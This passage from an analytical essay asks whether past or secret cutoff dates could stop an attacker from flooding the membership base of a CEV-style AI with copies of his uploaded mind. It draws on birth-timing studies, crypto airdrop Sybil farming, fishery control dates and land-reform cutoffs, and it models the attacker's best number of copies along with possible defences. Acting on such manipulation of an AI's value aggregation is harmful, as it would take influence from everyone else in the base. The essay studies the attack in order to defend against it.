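On 11 May 2004, the Australian government announced a payment of A$3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July, giving parents seven weeks' notice. *Born on the first of July* (Gans and Leigh, 2009) estimates that families moved more than 1,000 births past the cutoff, about a quarter of them by more than a week. Australia recorded 490 births on 30 June and 978 on 1 July, the most on any day in thirty years. Most of the change came from postponed inductions and caesareans.

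To get this estimate, Gans and Leigh had to work out how many babies would have been born each day without the bonus. *Baby Bonuses* (Deutscher and Breunig, 2016) describes the method used by Gans and Leigh. They took the logarithm of daily births in the fortnights before and after 1 July, from 1975 to 2004. They then ran a regression that allowed for the week, the day of the year and public holidays, and looked for an additional jump after the start date in 2004. They found that parents had moved about 10% of the births due in the preceding fortnight. Brunner and Kuhn quote 6% from the same study, but that figure covers 28 days.

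The reward was smaller than it looks, because the bonus replaced an older allowance and a tax refund for first children. Deutscher and Breunig calculate that the median family with a baby in June 2004 would have gained about A$1,700 from the new system, or two weeks' average earnings, and about a quarter of families would not have gained at all. They also compare the event with two others. In February 1996, a new allowance worth A$1,030 in 2004 money moved 4% of births. In July 2006, an increase in the bonus worth only A$780 moved 6%. They suggest the response grew partly because caesareans had risen from about 20% to 30% of births, which made deliveries easier to schedule. This fits the model's prediction that people respond more as responding gets easier, though two events ten years apart can't rule out other explanations.

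Germany is a second test, with larger sums. Until the end of 2006, parents could receive €300 a month for two years or €450 a month for one, subject to income limits. For children born from 1 January 2007, a parent who stayed at home received 67% of their previous net income for a year, up to €1,800 a month. In the most extreme case, parents received almost €20,000 more if their baby was born just after midnight rather than just before. The governing coalition published a draft law in June 2006, when babies due around New Year had already been conceived.

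Births around New Year are hard to compare with births at other times, because hospitals schedule fewer deliveries on holidays and weekends. Neugart and Ohlsson (2012), in *Economic incentives and the timing of births*, dealt with this by using women without jobs as a comparison group, since the reform gave them little or nothing to gain by waiting. They looked at the last week of December and the first week of January, and calculated what percentage of the fortnight's births fell in January:

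| Mothers | 2004/05 | 2005/06 | 2006/07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 50.2% | 49.4% | 57.0% |
| Not employed | 51.8% | 50.6% | 53.0% |

The employed women's percentage rose by 5.2 to 5.6 points more than the other group's, depending on which earlier year is used for comparison. Employed women had 11,580 babies in that fortnight, so this comes to slightly more than 600 moved births. As a check, the paper compared the two earlier years with each other and found a difference of only 0.4 points.

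The true number of attempts was probably higher. Some women due earlier in December seem to have delayed birth, but only until the last week of the year, which hid part of that week's fall in births. After allowing for this, Neugart and Ohlsson estimate that 17% to 19% of the births due in the last week moved into January. Tamm (2009), in *The Impact of a Large Parental Leave Benefit Reform on the Timing of Birth*, puts the total at more than 1,000. According to *Financial incentives, timing of births, and infant health* (2017), postponed caesareans and inductions account for nearly 80% of the shift.

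Some parents may have changed only the recorded time of birth, not the birth itself. Neugart and Ohlsson quote a midwife who told reporters that her colleagues did not cheat, and a hospital doctor who said that the clocks in his corridors all ran slightly differently. A membership cutoff would put the same pressure on whoever records the time of birth.

### Earlier births and additional children

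The Australian and German payments rewarded parents for waiting, whereas a membership cutoff would reward them for hurrying, as happened in Spain. In May 2010, the Spanish government announced that a €2,500 payment for new babies would stop at the end of the year. Borra, González and Sevilla (2016) found that more than 2,000 families brought a birth forward from January to December, when about 9,000 babies were born each week. The babies who came early were about 250 grams lighter and together had more than 600 additional hospital stays in their first months. Hurrying seems more dangerous than waiting, since Deutscher and Breunig found no clear lasting harm to the Australian children whose births had been delayed. Despite the risk, a 2025 order on US citizenship prompted some expectant parents to ask for early deliveries.

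Parents can add someone to the base without having an extra child, by bringing a birth forward a few days. A baby due on 3 January counts under a New Year cutoff if a doctor delivers it on 30 December. The possible gain is small because this only works for pregnancies that are nearly complete. If parents all over the world brought forward 10% of the births due in the fortnight after a cutoff, the base would gain about 500,000 members, or 0.006%. Those babies would also come from families with very different values, so no single group would gain much.

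It is harder to tell when a deadline produces an additional child. The Spanish government gave 33 weeks' notice, which is too short for a couple to conceive and have a full-term baby. Yet González and Trommlerová, who allowed separately for births that families had brought forward, found that births rose by 4.1% for a time before the payment ended because fewer women had abortions. A window shorter than a pregnancy can therefore produce some additional children, but only from pregnancies that have already begun.

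Austria came closest to giving parents enough time to conceive a child in response to the news. By early March 1996, it was clear that the government would abolish a payment of up to €1,090 for children born from 1 January 1997. With a pregnancy of average length, couples had about 23 days to conceive a child who would be born before the cutoff. Brunner and Kuhn found about 8% more births in December 1996 than the trend and usual seasonal pattern predicted, or 591 extra births in one version of the calculation. Working backwards from recorded lengths of pregnancy, they also found 631 more conceptions than expected in March. Caesareans did not rise in December, so the extra births came mainly from couples who had responded early, by conceiving in March.

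These couples may have had a child sooner than they had planned. That wouldn't matter for a membership cutoff, since a baby conceived in March gets in and one conceived in June does not, but it does matter for predicting the effect of a longer window. Couples can bring forward only the children they were going to have anyway, and after that they have to decide to have a larger family, so one can't assume the 8% from three weeks would continue for ten years.

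In the US, a child born by 31 December can reduce the parents' tax bill for that year. Neugart and Ohlsson cite a 1999 study by Dickert-Conlin and Chandra, which found that tax incentives moved almost 14% of births from the first week of January to the last week of December. Later research cited by Deutscher and Breunig found a relatively small effect. Parents know this deadline years in advance, but they lose only one year's benefit if they miss it, while missing a membership cutoff permanently excludes the child.

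Permanent payments may lead to larger families. *The impact of the Baby Bonus payment in New South Wales* (Lain, Ford and colleagues, 2009) studied the state's birth rates from 1997 to 2006, and Brunner and Kuhn cite it as evidence that the bonus raised fertility. Neugart and Ohlsson say their own study can't show whether the German reform raised fertility. Another study of that reform, *Parental Leave Benefit and Differential Fertility Responses* (2015), found that mothers who had just qualified for the new benefit had fewer further children at first, but started to catch up by the end of the third year. Counting births too soon would therefore have made a delay look like a decision to have fewer children.

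These studies don't test the race between rivals. An Australian family received A$3,000 however many other families did, so no parent had a reason to react to other parents' births. In the extrapolation base, each new member reduces everybody else's weight, which drives the two attackers in the model from 81 billion copies to 500 billion. The parents also couldn't make a thousand children at once, or ensure that their children would grow up to agree with them. The studies do show that a few weeks' notice and a modest reward are enough to make ordinary people reschedule something as serious as a birth.

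Most parents didn't try to change the timing of a birth. About 90% of the babies due in Australia in the last fortnight of June 2004 arrived when they would have anyway. Such restraint keeps the total effect small when people add members by having children, but it would hardly help if they could add them by copying, because one attacker with enough hardware could add more members in a week than all the world's parents could in a century.

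## Does a past or secret date prevent the race?

If a cutoff date has already passed when it is announced, an attacker who starts copying himself that day is too late. But someone who guessed that the rule was coming could have started earlier, and someone who doubts that the date will stay fixed still has a reason to start afterwards.

The earlier model can include this doubt in the same way as doubt about whether the AI will ever apply the rule. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance that copies he makes now will count. If V is still the value of full control, N the number of other people and c the cost of a copy, his best number of copies becomes

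n = √(qVN/c) − N

An attacker who has both doubts multiplies the two probabilities together. With the same numbers as before, the results are:

| Chance that copies count (q) | Best number of copies | Share of the base if they do count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 billion | 91% |
| 10% | 20 billion | 72% |
| 5% | 12 billion | 60% |
| 2% | 4.6 billion | 37% |
| 1% | 0.9 billion | 11% |
| Below 0.8% | None | 0% |

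A past date can be fairly credible and still fail to deter an attacker. When q falls from 100% to 10%, he is much less likely to win anything, but if he wins he still gets 72% of the base. The organisers have to bring q close to 0.8% before he loses interest. If copies become a hundred times cheaper, they are worth making even when q is one in 12,500.

Having children to add members is harder to justify because children cost so much. If control is worth $100 trillion and q is 1%, an added member has to cost less than $125 to be worthwhile. Even if control is worth a hundred times as much, the limit is $12,500, which is less than the Spanish estimate for a child's first three years. Some parents could still be tempted to have children for their weight if they only half believed in a past date. A 1% chance of the date changing would remove nearly all of that motive, but not the motive to copy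 minds.

### Preparing for a date that nobody has announced

Cryptocurrency projects have tested undisclosed cutoffs many times, with real money. In an airdrop, a project gives free tokens to the addresses, or accounts, that used its service before a cutoff called the snapshot. Projects often announce the snapshot only after taking it. A new address costs almost nothing, as *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) points out, so one person can use hundreds of them to collect the tokens hundreds of times. This is a Sybil attack, and people who do it for airdrops call it farming.

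In mid-September 2020, the exchange Uniswap announced a gift of tokens to everyone who had used it before 1 September. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, count 221,087 addresses that received tokens. At least half of them received exactly the minimum of 400 tokens, worth roughly $1,200 at the time. People who opened an account after hearing the news got nothing, but someone who already happened to have traded from ten addresses got ten gifts.

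People then began to expect the same from other projects. According to *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023), six of the twelve notable airdrops between 2014 and 2022 were retrospective, meaning the project issued its tokens after it had launched. A farmer who wanted the next one only had to find a popular service without a token and start using it from many addresses. Messias and colleagues cite the 2021 airdrop of the exchange dYdX as a case where farmers prepared before any official announcement.

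The best measurements of this behaviour come from *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which studied Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. On 6 May 2022, Hop published rules that rewarded people who had used it by 1 April. The study took 150 groups of addresses, 3,551 in all, that other users had reported as farms and Hop had confirmed. To find money passing quickly through a group, it looked for transfers between the group's addresses, across different blockchains, made within half an hour of each other and within 1% of the same value. These transfers rose sharply in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was reporting rumours of airdrops, so the farmers had responded to the rules months before Hop published them.

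The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so some of the rise could be due to higher activity among all users. The funding is harder to explain innocently, since in 83 of the 150 groups a single address had supplied money to more than 80% of the other addresses.

Farming was also risky. To qualify, an address needed at least two transfers worth $1,000 or more in total, and each transfer carried fees. Luo and colleagues calculated what each group would have earned if Hop had not disqualified it. About 69% would have made a profit, usually less than $10,000, and the rest would still have lost money. Many people will therefore pay to create identities for an uncertain reward, including some who have misjudged the odds. The organisers of an AI project can't rely on a low q to deter attackers who think it is high.

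Hop identified about 24% of the addresses that first seemed eligible (10,253 of 43,058) as Sybil attackers, according to the security company Beosin (2023).

Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, tried harder in 2023. It took its snapshot on 6 February and announced the airdrop in mid-March. The data firm Nansen, which worked on the distribution, gave addresses points for past activity and required at least three. Only 625,143 addresses qualified, about 28% of those that had moved money onto the network. A Nansen analyst told The Block that more than a million wallets had done all their trading within two days, which she considered suspicious. The project also mapped transactions between accounts to find those with a common owner, which the Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* calls "Sybil hunting".

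Even so, the outside researchers X-explore and WuBlockchain estimated that 148,595 of the eligible addresses were Sybils and would receive 21.8% of the tokens, DL News reports. Nobody has a reliable list of the true owners, so this figure depends on the researchers' own test for identifying farms. But even if the true share was only half that, farmers still got about a tenth of the tokens despite an undisclosed date and a careful search.

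LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, used something closer to a secret cutoff. It announced in December 2023 that an airdrop was coming, but users didn't know which day would count until after the snapshot on 1 May 2024. Luo and colleagues found another sharp rise in transfers within reported farms after the announcement. The average value of each transfer fell well below its level before and afterwards, as one would expect if people were making transfers mainly to build a record of activity. Hiding the date didn't stop them, because they could keep farming until the snapshot.

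The number of identities one person can run depends mostly on effort. Messias and colleagues describe a farmer on another network, ZKsync, who used more than 20,000 accounts and set up a fake exchange for them to trade on. Dr. Evil would find copying himself harder than opening an account, at least at first, but he would also stand to gain far more than a few hundred dollars an address.

The organisers of an AI project can hope for better results because the AI may extrapolate humanity's wishes only once, whereas farmers could learn from each airdrop what the next would probably reward. But anyone can already read about Dr. Evil's attack and the proposals for a past cutoff, so a well-informed attacker would not need to have seen the rule in use.

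Some of the defences that work for airdrops also fail here. Messias and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Yaish and Livshits that a project can limit its losses by fixing the total gift in advance and dividing it equally. The extrapolation base already does this with influence, so inflating the membership harms the other members instead of the project. LayerZero let farmers keep 15% of their tokens if they confessed. In Luo and colleagues' model, a farmer accepts such an offer if he thinks his chance of getting caught is at least 85%. If Dr. Evil confessed on those terms, he would keep 150 billion of his trillion members, who would make up 95% of the base.

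### Will the authors keep to the date?

An attacker who missed a past cutoff can still hope that the people who set it will choose a later one. His q is then roughly the chance that they move the date multiplied by the chance that the new rule admits his copies. If he puts these at 20% and 25%, q is 5%, and he should make 12 billion copies.

Whoever set a past cutoff would come under pressure to move it even if nobody were trying to cheat. About 130 million babies are born each year, all of whom would fall outside it. If the date were 2004 and the AI ran in 2045, more than half the people alive would be excluded. They and their parents could reasonably ask for a later date, and an attacker could support their campaign without mentioning his archive. Brazil has moved a cutoff for claims to public land in much the same way.

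US fishery managers have long faced the same problem. When a fishery has too many boats, a regional council may decide to limit access, usually by giving permits or quotas to people with a record of fishing there. News of the plan gives people a reason to buy boats and start building a record, which makes the overfishing worse. To prevent this, the council publishes a control date in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and warns that anyone who enters the fishery after that date may not qualify.

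The important words are "may not". Control-date notices normally add that the council can choose a different date or decide not to limit access at all. The council is right to be cautious, because it has not yet studied the options or heard from the public. But a fisher who reads the notice can see that q is well above zero.

Alaska's halibut and sablefish fishery shows how long a manager may have to keep to a past cutoff date. The plan to divide the catch among individual owners gave initial quotas only to people whose boats had landed fish between 1988 and 1990. The government didn't issue the final rule until late 1993, and fishing under it began in 1995. Fishers who had started in the meantime objected to being ignored. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the earlier years. It accepted that if fishing had continued to count while officials were considering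 the rule, people would have fished and bought boats just to get quota, but it thought a gap this long was close to the limit of what was reasonable.

The managers of the Pacific coast whiting fishery set a control date of 6 November 2003 and started their quota system in 2011. They kept to that date for fishing boats, counting catches up to 2003, but for fish processors they also counted 2004. Businesses that had grown since those years sued, and in 2011 a judge ruled that the government had not justified ignoring the later years. The government reconsidered and kept its original choice, which an appeals court approved in 2016. For nearly thirteen years, anyone who had kept building a record after the control date still had a chance that it would count.

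The businesses had a good argument, because federal law requires fishery managers to take present participation into account. People born after an AI's cutoff could make a similar one. If infants belong in the base because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, so does a child born in 2030. People who set a past date would be resisting a claim based on their own principles, so they would be poorly placed to promise never to give way.

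The authors could make the promise easier to keep by treating children and copies differently. They could state from the beginning that any later date would admit only people born in the ordinary way, and that copies will always share their original's membership. Popular pressure on behalf of the excluded children could then succeed without helping Dr. Evil, whose q would depend on a second, much less popular change to the rule. Having children in the hope of a later date would become a better bet, but that is a slow and expensive way to gain influence.

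This works less well if the copies can speak for themselves. A billion running uploads, unlike an archive of inactive minds, could give interviews and make friends, and many people would come to think it unjust to leave them out. The model treats q as fixed, but it might rise with the number of copies. An attacker might then find it worthwhile to make many sympathetic minds, even if a few would have no chance of being included.

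### A date before anyone could copy a mind

The case for a past cutoff is strongest if the date falls before anyone could copy a mind. Even an attacker who had predicted the rule perfectly could have exploited it only by having children. The date doesn't need to be secret or a surprise, as long as whoever sets it holds to it.

Any date up to the present meets this condition. As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. In 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published a map of all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Other researchers used a simplified simulation based on the map to predict which neurons control feeding. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a map of connections leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves.

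Researchers at Harvard and Google have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of a brain. The images take up 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, images of a whole brain would take up more than a million petabytes, although an upload made from them might be much smaller. The upload would also have to think and remember as the person did, and nobody has yet shown this for an upload of even a fly.

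If the organisers adopted a cutoff today, they could be certain that the base contained no uploads. They could be less sure about a date in 2045, when Dr. Evil's scanner might exist without anybody else knowing. They could still wait until 2045 and choose 2026 as a past date, but they would then have to defend it against objections from about two and a half billion people born in between, and an attacker would have had years to speculate about whether the organisers would succeed.

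The argument depends on the base being limited to humans. Anyone with an AI model's file can already copy it as often as they like. If the organisers included AI systems, no recent date would be safe, and they would need some other way to stop people from copying those systems to add members.

### Keeping a future date secret

A cutoff set before copying became possible leaves out everyone born since. The organisers might therefore prefer a date closer to when the AI runs, and try to prevent inflation by keeping the date secret.

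The most complete form of secrecy would be to hide the whole project. One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* proposed in 2010 that someone should run CEV in secret, but admitted that they would distrust anybody who did. An attacker can't respond to a project he has never heard of, but the rest of the world can't check it either, and the people running it could extrapolate only themselves and say they had included everybody. Running CEV in secret would also mean giving up Yudkowsky's hope that people could agree on CEV beforehand and hold its builders to it.

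Hiding only the date requires less trust, but somebody still has to know it. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The date would be extremely valuable to a buyer who could rent enormous amounts of hardware for that day, and one of the 50 might also be the attacker.

A secret date can create damaging suspicion even if nobody leaks it. Messias and colleagues describe claims that a manager at the blockchain company AltLayer had used inside knowledge to make $200,000 from its airdrop. People later dismissed this as a coincidence, but outsiders had no easy way to tell. An AI project with a secret date would face similar accusations on a much larger scale. Whatever date it revealed, some groups would have been growing just before it and others just after, and those who lost out would wonder whether the organisers had planned it that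 way.

Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop an attacker who can keep his copies until the date comes. An archive that he makes today and keeps will cover every future date, so secrecy stops only the people who would otherwise have waited until the last moment.

Keeping the archive could be very cheap. Dr. Evil's trillion compressed copies take up about as much space as 300 separate uploads. If an upload is a petabyte and disks cost $20 a terabyte, the disks cost $6 million. With control worth $100 trillion, that is a good investment if q, the chance that the archive will count, is above about one in 16 million. If he also has to spend a billion dollars on a scanner, q must be above about one in 100,000. No organiser could make a date uncertain enough, or a promise believable enough, to convince a determined attacker that q is lower than that.

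The organisers can raise the cost by requiring each mind to be running at the cutoff. Secrecy does help in this case. If Dr. Evil knows the exact hour, he has to pay for only one hour of computing per copy. If he knows only that the cutoff will fall within the next ten years, he may have to run every copy for 87,660 hours.

The attacker might respond by running the copies very slowly. Another commenter on the story worried that a huge number of slow minds would outweigh fewer people living at normal speed, and suggested weighting each mind by how much computing it would receive in future. MugaSofer pointed out that the slowest possible speed is zero. The organisers would therefore have to specify a minimum speed, but an attacker with fast hardware could still switch among his copies so that each met the minimum on average. Requiring every copy to meet it continuously would be more effective,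 if somebody could inspect the records.

### How could the organisers prove that they had not changed the date?

Cryptography offers a partial answer to the suspicion that the organisers picked a date late to suit themselves. They can publish a commitment, which fixes the date now without revealing it:

1. The organisers choose a date and generate a random number about 78 digits long.
2. They compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the date and the number together.
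3. They publish the fingerprint widely, for example in several newspapers.
4. After the date has passed, they publish the date and the random number.
5. Anybody can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same fingerprint.

The random number keeps the date secret by creating far too many combinations to try. Without it, an ordinary computer could calculate the fingerprint of every possible date and find the one that matched, since ten years contain only about 316 million seconds. The organisers also cannot change the date later, because they could not find another date and number that match the fingerprint.

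The people who set a secret date could still cheat by publishing 3,652 fingerprints in obscure places, one for each day of a decade, and later revealing only the one they liked. To prevent this, they need to say in advance where the single valid fingerprint will appear. They might also refuse to reveal the date if it turned out badly for them. A standard remedy is to divide the secret among, say, nine trustees so that any five can recover it, although any five could then also leak it.

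A commitment makes leaks worse in one respect. Normally, an insider who sells a date has to persuade the buyer that it is real. If he also supplies the random number, the buyer can quickly check the date against the published fingerprint, and will pay more for it.

The fingerprint also does not oblige anyone to use the date. It would expose organisers who announced a different one, but they might change the date openly and say they had listened to the public. A commitment can therefore show when the organisers chose the date and still leave an attacker's q almost as high as before. To lower q, the organisers would need something that stops them from changing the rule, such as a requirement that several rival governments all approve any amendment.

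The second remedy is to have nobody choose the date. The organisers draw it from public randomness, a source of unpredictable numbers that everyone can see and no single party controls. One such source is drand, a service run jointly by a number of independent organisations, which publishes a new random value every few seconds. A draw could work like this:

1. The organisers publish a list of eligible dates, for instance the 3,652 days from 1 January 2010 to 31 December 2019.
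2. They name the source and the moment they will use, such as the first drand value after noon on a particular day next month.
3. They publish the formula: divide the value by 3,652 and take the remainder, with 0 for the first day on the list and 3,651 for the last.
4. When the moment comes, anybody can do the calculation and get the same date.

No insider knows the result beforehand, so there is nothing to leak or sell. To influence the draw, an attacker would have to corrupt several of the organisations behind the source. The organisers could make this harder by combining the source's value with national lottery numbers. They also have to state in advance what happens if the source fails. Otherwise they could blame a technical fault for a result they disliked, and draw again.

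The list of possible dates matters more than the draw, because a list that includes future dates still gives people a reason to make copies. If it covers the next ten years, the organisers can keep the date secret even from themselves by waiting until the decade is over to draw it. But Dr. Evil can fill his archive with copies on the first day and keep them until the draw. Whoever writes the list also still decides which decade it covers.

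## What do land-reform cutoff dates show?

A government that limits how much land a family may own, or gives titles to settlers on public land, has to decide which holdings count and as of what date. People who expect the decision rearrange their holdings before it is made. Several Indian states, Brazil and South Africa chose cutoff dates that had already passed, with very different results.

### India: transfers made after the bill

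From the 1950s on, Indian states passed laws that put a ceiling on how much farmland one family or person could hold. The state would take anything above the ceiling and give it to people with little or no land. But a ceiling applies to each holder separately, so an owner can escape it by increasing the number of holders. If the limit is 15 acres and he has 60, he can give 15 acres each to three married sons, and the family keeps everything. He can also register a field in the name of a servant or friend who agrees to leave him in control, which Indians call a benami holding. Legislatures often took years over these laws, so owners had plenty of time to make such transfers.

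The southern state of Kerala responded by setting a cutoff date in the past. Its government published a land reform bill on 15 September 1963, and the sections on ceilings came into force on 1 April 1964. *Section 84(1) in Kerala Land Reforms Act, 1963* (State of Kerala, 1963) invalidates most voluntary transfers made after the bill's publication. An owner therefore gained nothing by dividing his estate after reading the bill. The exceptions cover partition, in which joint owners divide what they already share, and transfers to people who had been tenants of the land since before 27 July 1960. The legislature removed two other exceptions in 1972.

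As amended, the section applies regardless of why an owner gave land away. In *State of Kerala & Ors Vs. Philomina & Ors* (1976), people who had received land as gifts argued that the givers had acted out of natural love and affection. The Supreme Court of India dismissed their appeals. Some of the givers may well have been sincere, but a rule based only on the date can't distinguish them from those who weren't.

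Uttar Pradesh tried to protect honest sellers. Under a 1973 amendment to its ceiling law, officials ignore transfers made after 24 January 1971 unless the owner proves that he sold in good faith, for an adequate price, and not to a nominal buyer. This is fairer than Kerala's rule, but officials must investigate motives. An AI would have the same problem if it were asked to ignore only those births and copies that people meant as an attack on CEV.

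Kerala's cutoff date also did not cover all land. The state originally exempted the Kayal lands, a group of rice fields, from the ceiling. It ended the exemption on 1 January 1970 but did not make the change retroactive. The Supreme Court of India therefore held that the 1963 date did not invalidate transfers of these fields made before the exemption ended, so their owners had more than six years to divide them.

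Because Kerala exempted plantations, an owner could also evade the law by changing the land's use instead of transferring it. *The Taluk Land Board vs. Dr. Babu Oomen Thomas* quotes a section requiring officials to disregard any such conversion made after the act began. The act began after the bill was published, so owners who planted quickly had an advantage. The State of Kerala's *Section 84(2) in Kerala Land Reforms Act, 1963* (1963) adds another date, 1 July 1969, for transfers by holders other than families and single adults, so Kerala had different dates for different kinds of evasion.

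Even the 1963 date came too late to stop owners who had predicted the bill, though it did stop those who only reacted to it. Kerala had already passed a land-ceiling law in 1960, which the courts partly struck down, so anyone following politics could have divided an estate well before September 1963.

According to official counts from the past two decades, Indian states have declared roughly seven million acres surplus, about 2% of the country's farmed area. They have distributed about five million of those acres, or about 1.5% of the farmed area, to between five and six million recipients. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states from 1958 to 1992 and found that reforms to tenants' rights were associated with less rural poverty, while land-ceiling laws had no clear effect.

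Evasion is a common explanation for these poor results, but high ceilings, exemptions and long lawsuits contributed too. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because successful evasion leaves very little evidence. For example, a field that an owner transferred to his nephew in 1958 appears in the records as an ordinary small farm.

Kerala's most useful precedent for an extrapolation base is that the cutoff date came no later than the first official text of the rule. The Kayal lands are a warning about exemptions. If the organisers of an AI project initially left AI systems out of the base and admitted them years later, they would need to state that the original cutoff applied to those systems too. Otherwise, anyone who had copied those systems in the meantime would benefit.

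Evading a land ceiling does much less harm than inflating the base, however, because the amount of land is fixed. If an owner gives 45 acres to his sons, the worst outcome for the landless is that he keeps what he already had, whereas an attacker who adds a trillion members to the base takes weight from everyone else. The landowner's accomplices are also riskier, because a servant who owns a field on paper may decide to keep it, while an attacker has more reason to trust a copy of himself.

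Reversing the two kinds of evasion also affects the people involved differently. When a court voids a gift of land, the field returns to its previous owner, and the son who received it is no worse off than before the gift. If the organisers exclude a child whose parents had them to gain extra weight, the child still exists, has wishes, and had no part in the scheme.

### Brazil: a past date that keeps moving

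About a tenth of the Amazon is public land that no government has assigned a use. The World Bank's *One way to curb land grabbing in the Amazon?* attributes a quarter of the region's deforestation to this land. Land grabbers clear the forest to show that they are using the land, then ask for a title to it.

The Brazilian government has repeatedly legalised irregular land claims. In 1976 the military regime allowed people to regularise up to 60,000 hectares that they had acquired illegally "but in good faith", according to *Land Grabbing and Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Sant'Anna, Bragança and colleagues, 2026). The current system dates from 2009, and its cutoff has since changed, as the compiled text of *Lei nº 11.952, de 25 de junho de 2009* (Presidência da República, 2009) shows. Since 2017, occupiers who arrived before the main cutoff have been able to get title to the land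 free or at a low price, and some later arrivals have been able to buy it at the highest price on the official list.

| Measure | Low price if occupied before | Full price if occupied by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of June 2009 | 1 December 2004 | No such route | Amended in 2017 |
| Law of July 2017 | 22 July 2008 | December 2011 | In force |
| Measure of December 2019 | 5 May 2014 | December 2018 | Lapsed in 2020 |

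The difference in price is large. Under the Presidência da República's text of the law as of October 2023, the smallest plots are free, and larger ones cost 10% to 50% of the lowest price on the official list. The 2017 law also raised the maximum area from 1,500 to 2,500 hectares.

Each of these dates was already several years old when the government announced its main rule, so nobody could respond to a new law by rushing to meet its low-price date. But somebody who occupied land in 2010 knew that the 2009 law excluded him, and from 2017 he could buy the land if he met the other conditions. The latest qualifying date moved forward by seven years between the first two laws, which were about eight years apart. Anyone who expected the date to keep moving had a good reason to occupy land and wait.

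The 2019 change was a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but expires unless Congress approves it. The Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória* states the main date plainly, but the later one is harder to find because it depends on a clause about occupations at least a year old. Brenda Brito of Imazon, a research institute on the Amazon, explained to IHU (2019) that the measure in practice forgave invasions up to the 2018 election campaign. The Presidência da República (2019) presented it as an improvement on the earlier laws. Federal prosecutors called the new date unconstitutional in the MPF's *Nota Técnica Conjunta 1/2020* (2020) and described a cycle in which occupation leads to more clearing and more violent disputes over land.

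Imazon's *Avaliacao do relatorio do senador Carlos Favaro sobre projetos de lei* (2021) explains that after the measure lapsed, its supporters turned to two bills. Senator Irajá Abreu, who had handled the measure in Congress, introduced one of them with a main date of 25 May 2012. A draft from December 2021 went further and would have accepted occupations that began at least five years before the new law took effect, according to the Instituto Socioambiental's *Novo texto do 'PL da Grilagem' no Senado agrava retrocessos*. Each delay in Congress would therefore have moved the cutoff later. Even someone who occupied land on the day the draft appeared would have met the cutoff if the law had taken effect five years afterward.

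The Senate has been slow to act. It has had a proposal to change the cutoff date, *Projeto de Lei n° 510, de 2021* (Senado Federal, 2021), since February 2021. The Senate's record shows the bill still in committee, with more amendments arriving in September 2025. The date in force is therefore still 2008, or 2011 for those who pay full price.

### Did Brazilians act on the expectation?

Researchers disagree more about how much difference the incentive made than about the incentive itself. In *Stimulus for land grabbing and deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Brito, Barreto and colleagues (2019) forecast the risk that the 2017 law would lead to clearing on 19.6 million hectares. Sant'Anna and colleagues later used satellite data for 218,878 properties from 2012 to 2021 to measure what happened.

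They compared public land with private land because someone who clears public forest may be trying to claim it, while an owner who clears his own gains no new title. After 2018, annual clearing rose by 0.22 standard deviations more on public land than on private land. They attribute about 1,900 square kilometres of forest loss, or 6.4% of all clearing in the Brazilian Amazon from 2019 to 2021, to this difference.

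However, the rise came in the second year after the date moved. The satellite programme counts each year from August to July, so its 2018 figures cover almost exactly the first year after the law of July 2017. Clearing on public land did not rise relative to clearing on private land until the following year, which began during Jair Bolsonaro's campaign for president and included his first months in office.

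Bolsonaro wanted to give occupiers titles, but he also promised to end environmental fines, and in 2019 the authorities issued fewer fines than in any year of at least the previous ten. The study can't separate the effect of hoping for a title from the effect of fearing punishment less. Clearing also rose on indigenous land and in protected areas, where the law forbids titles whatever the date of occupation, which suggests that weaker enforcement mattered a good deal. On the other hand, the effect was notably large on farms in the government's titling programme that had not yet received a title.

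Occupiers of a protected area may also hope that the government will redraw its boundaries. On 15 July 2026, the Senate approved a bill to shrink the Jamanxim National Forest in the state of Pará and move the removed land into a looser category of protection, with the aim of allowing farming (Senado Notícias, *Senado aprova redução dos limites da Floresta Nacional do Jamanxim, no Pará*, 2026). Six days later, a network of environmental groups asked for a veto because the bill could legalise illegal occupations and encourage similar changes elsewhere (Gonçalves, *Observatório do Clima pede veto a PL do Jamanxim*, 2026). The bill does not change the occupation date, but it could help people who had not benefited from that date.

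The chance of success doesn't have to be high. Carrero's *Land grabbing in the Brazilian Amazon* found that, across about 300,000 square kilometres of the frontier, changes in the law by 2017 had legalised 4.2% of the land that people were claiming illegally in 2014. If an attacker in the earlier model thought his copies had a 4.2% chance of counting, he would still make about 10 billion of them. The comparison is loose, because the share of existing claims that were legalised is a poor guide to a new occupier's chances.

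Land grabbers can also earn money while they wait, by selling timber and grazing cattle, so a claim might be profitable even if nobody ever legalises it. An archive of inactive copies earns nothing, which should make people less willing to create one for a small chance that the copies will be admitted to the extrapolation base. Uploads that could do paid work would earn money as the land does, so their owner could afford to keep them until the rule changed.

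It is much easier to check when someone cleared a forest than when someone made a copy, because satellites can photograph a forest but not the contents of Dr. Evil's disks. Forgers in Brazil used to shut new land papers in with crickets to make them look old, and the Portuguese word for land grabbing, *grilagem*, comes from the word for cricket. Satellite images are now a better test. The 2019 measure would have let many more occupiers simply declare that they qualified, but it required an inspection if satellite images showed no sign of occupation before May 2014.

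Land grabbers want Brazil's date to move, but so do some families who have farmed the same plot for years without a title. Sant'Anna and colleagues cite research showing that deforestation declined on properties that received a title. A government can therefore do some good each time it accepts another group of occupiers, even though it also encourages the next group. The organisers of an AI project would face the same temptation if they considered admitting children born after the cutoff. Unlike Brazil's Congress, they have no history of extensions, so an attacker would have less evidence that they would give in.

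### South Africa: why 1913?

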